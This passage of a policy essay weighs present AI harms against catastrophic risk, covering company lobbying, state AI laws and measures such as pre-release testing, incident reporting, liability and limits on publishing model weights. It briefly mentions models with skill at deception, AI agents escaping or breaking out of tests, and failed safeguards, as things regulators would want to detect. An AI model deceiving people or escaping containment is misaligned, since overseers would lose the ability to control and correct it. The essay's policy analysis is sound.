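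Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, makes this case in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She argues that company leaders present faulty products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". In AI Now Institute's *OpenAI’s chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, Sarah Myers West, who runs the institute, objects that focusing on future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon".

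Companies support some rules and oppose others. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere. But the bill requires yearly outside audits from 2028, which is a real cost, and there is no sign that OpenAI avoided another rule in exchange for its endorsement.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gives companies their influence. Tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their own products while playing down the dangers, and warning the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so they are not neutral. Companies can also use the distraction objection for their own ends. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global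 affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out present challenges. Meta was publishing the weights of its models at the time and stood to lose from strict rules on frontier AI.

Gebru's argument would be much better supported if companies backed a law on catastrophic risk that also cancelled existing protections against discrimination, fraud or unsafe chatbots. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state laws on frontier AI, but this would mostly replace one set of rules on catastrophic risk with another. The bargain she fears would be a federal law that overrode state AI laws in general in exchange for safety tests on a few frontier models.

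### Where the two agendas want the same rules

People on both sides often ask for the same measures. Committees in Texas and Illinois recommended risk assessments for AI systems, although no state committee had discussed AI with goals of its own. Buolamwini wants a ban on autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill, and Richards and colleagues want to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Many people worried about extinction would support both measures.

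| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds higher error rates for some groups | Finds skill at hacking or deception |
| Incident reporting | Reveals wrongful arrests or harm to children | Reveals escapes and failed safeguards |
| Liability | Compensates victims and discourages carelessness | Discourages carelessness, but no court could award damages after extinction |
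| Removing bias from training data | Can reduce discrimination | Probably does little |
| Restricting the release of model weights | Can hinder outside scrutiny and protect large companies from competition | Prevents copies that nobody can recall |

The first three measures help with both kinds of harm only if they are designed to cover both. California requires large frontier developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, as MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* describes. Those summaries would not reveal that an employer's software rejects older applicants, and an audit of hiring software would not reveal whether a frontier model can break out of a test. But a regulator with the power to demand records, question engineers and protect whistleblowers could use that power to address both kinds of harm, which is why Lazar and colleagues favour institutions that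 reduce existing risks and can take on new ones.

Efforts to prevent extinction and efforts to reduce present harms conflict most clearly over whether to publish model weights. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on publishing them might help contain a dangerous AI but could make systems less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A government could reduce the conflict by restricting only the few models that fail tests for dangerous abilities and giving independent researchers access to those. Universities and small companies could then keep using the rest.

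Even with shared rules, regulators would still have to choose which kinds of staff to employ. An agency can use one reporting system for wrongful arrests and escaped AI agents, but the two take different skills to investigate, so an expert in discrimination law cannot easily take over an inquiry into a break-in.
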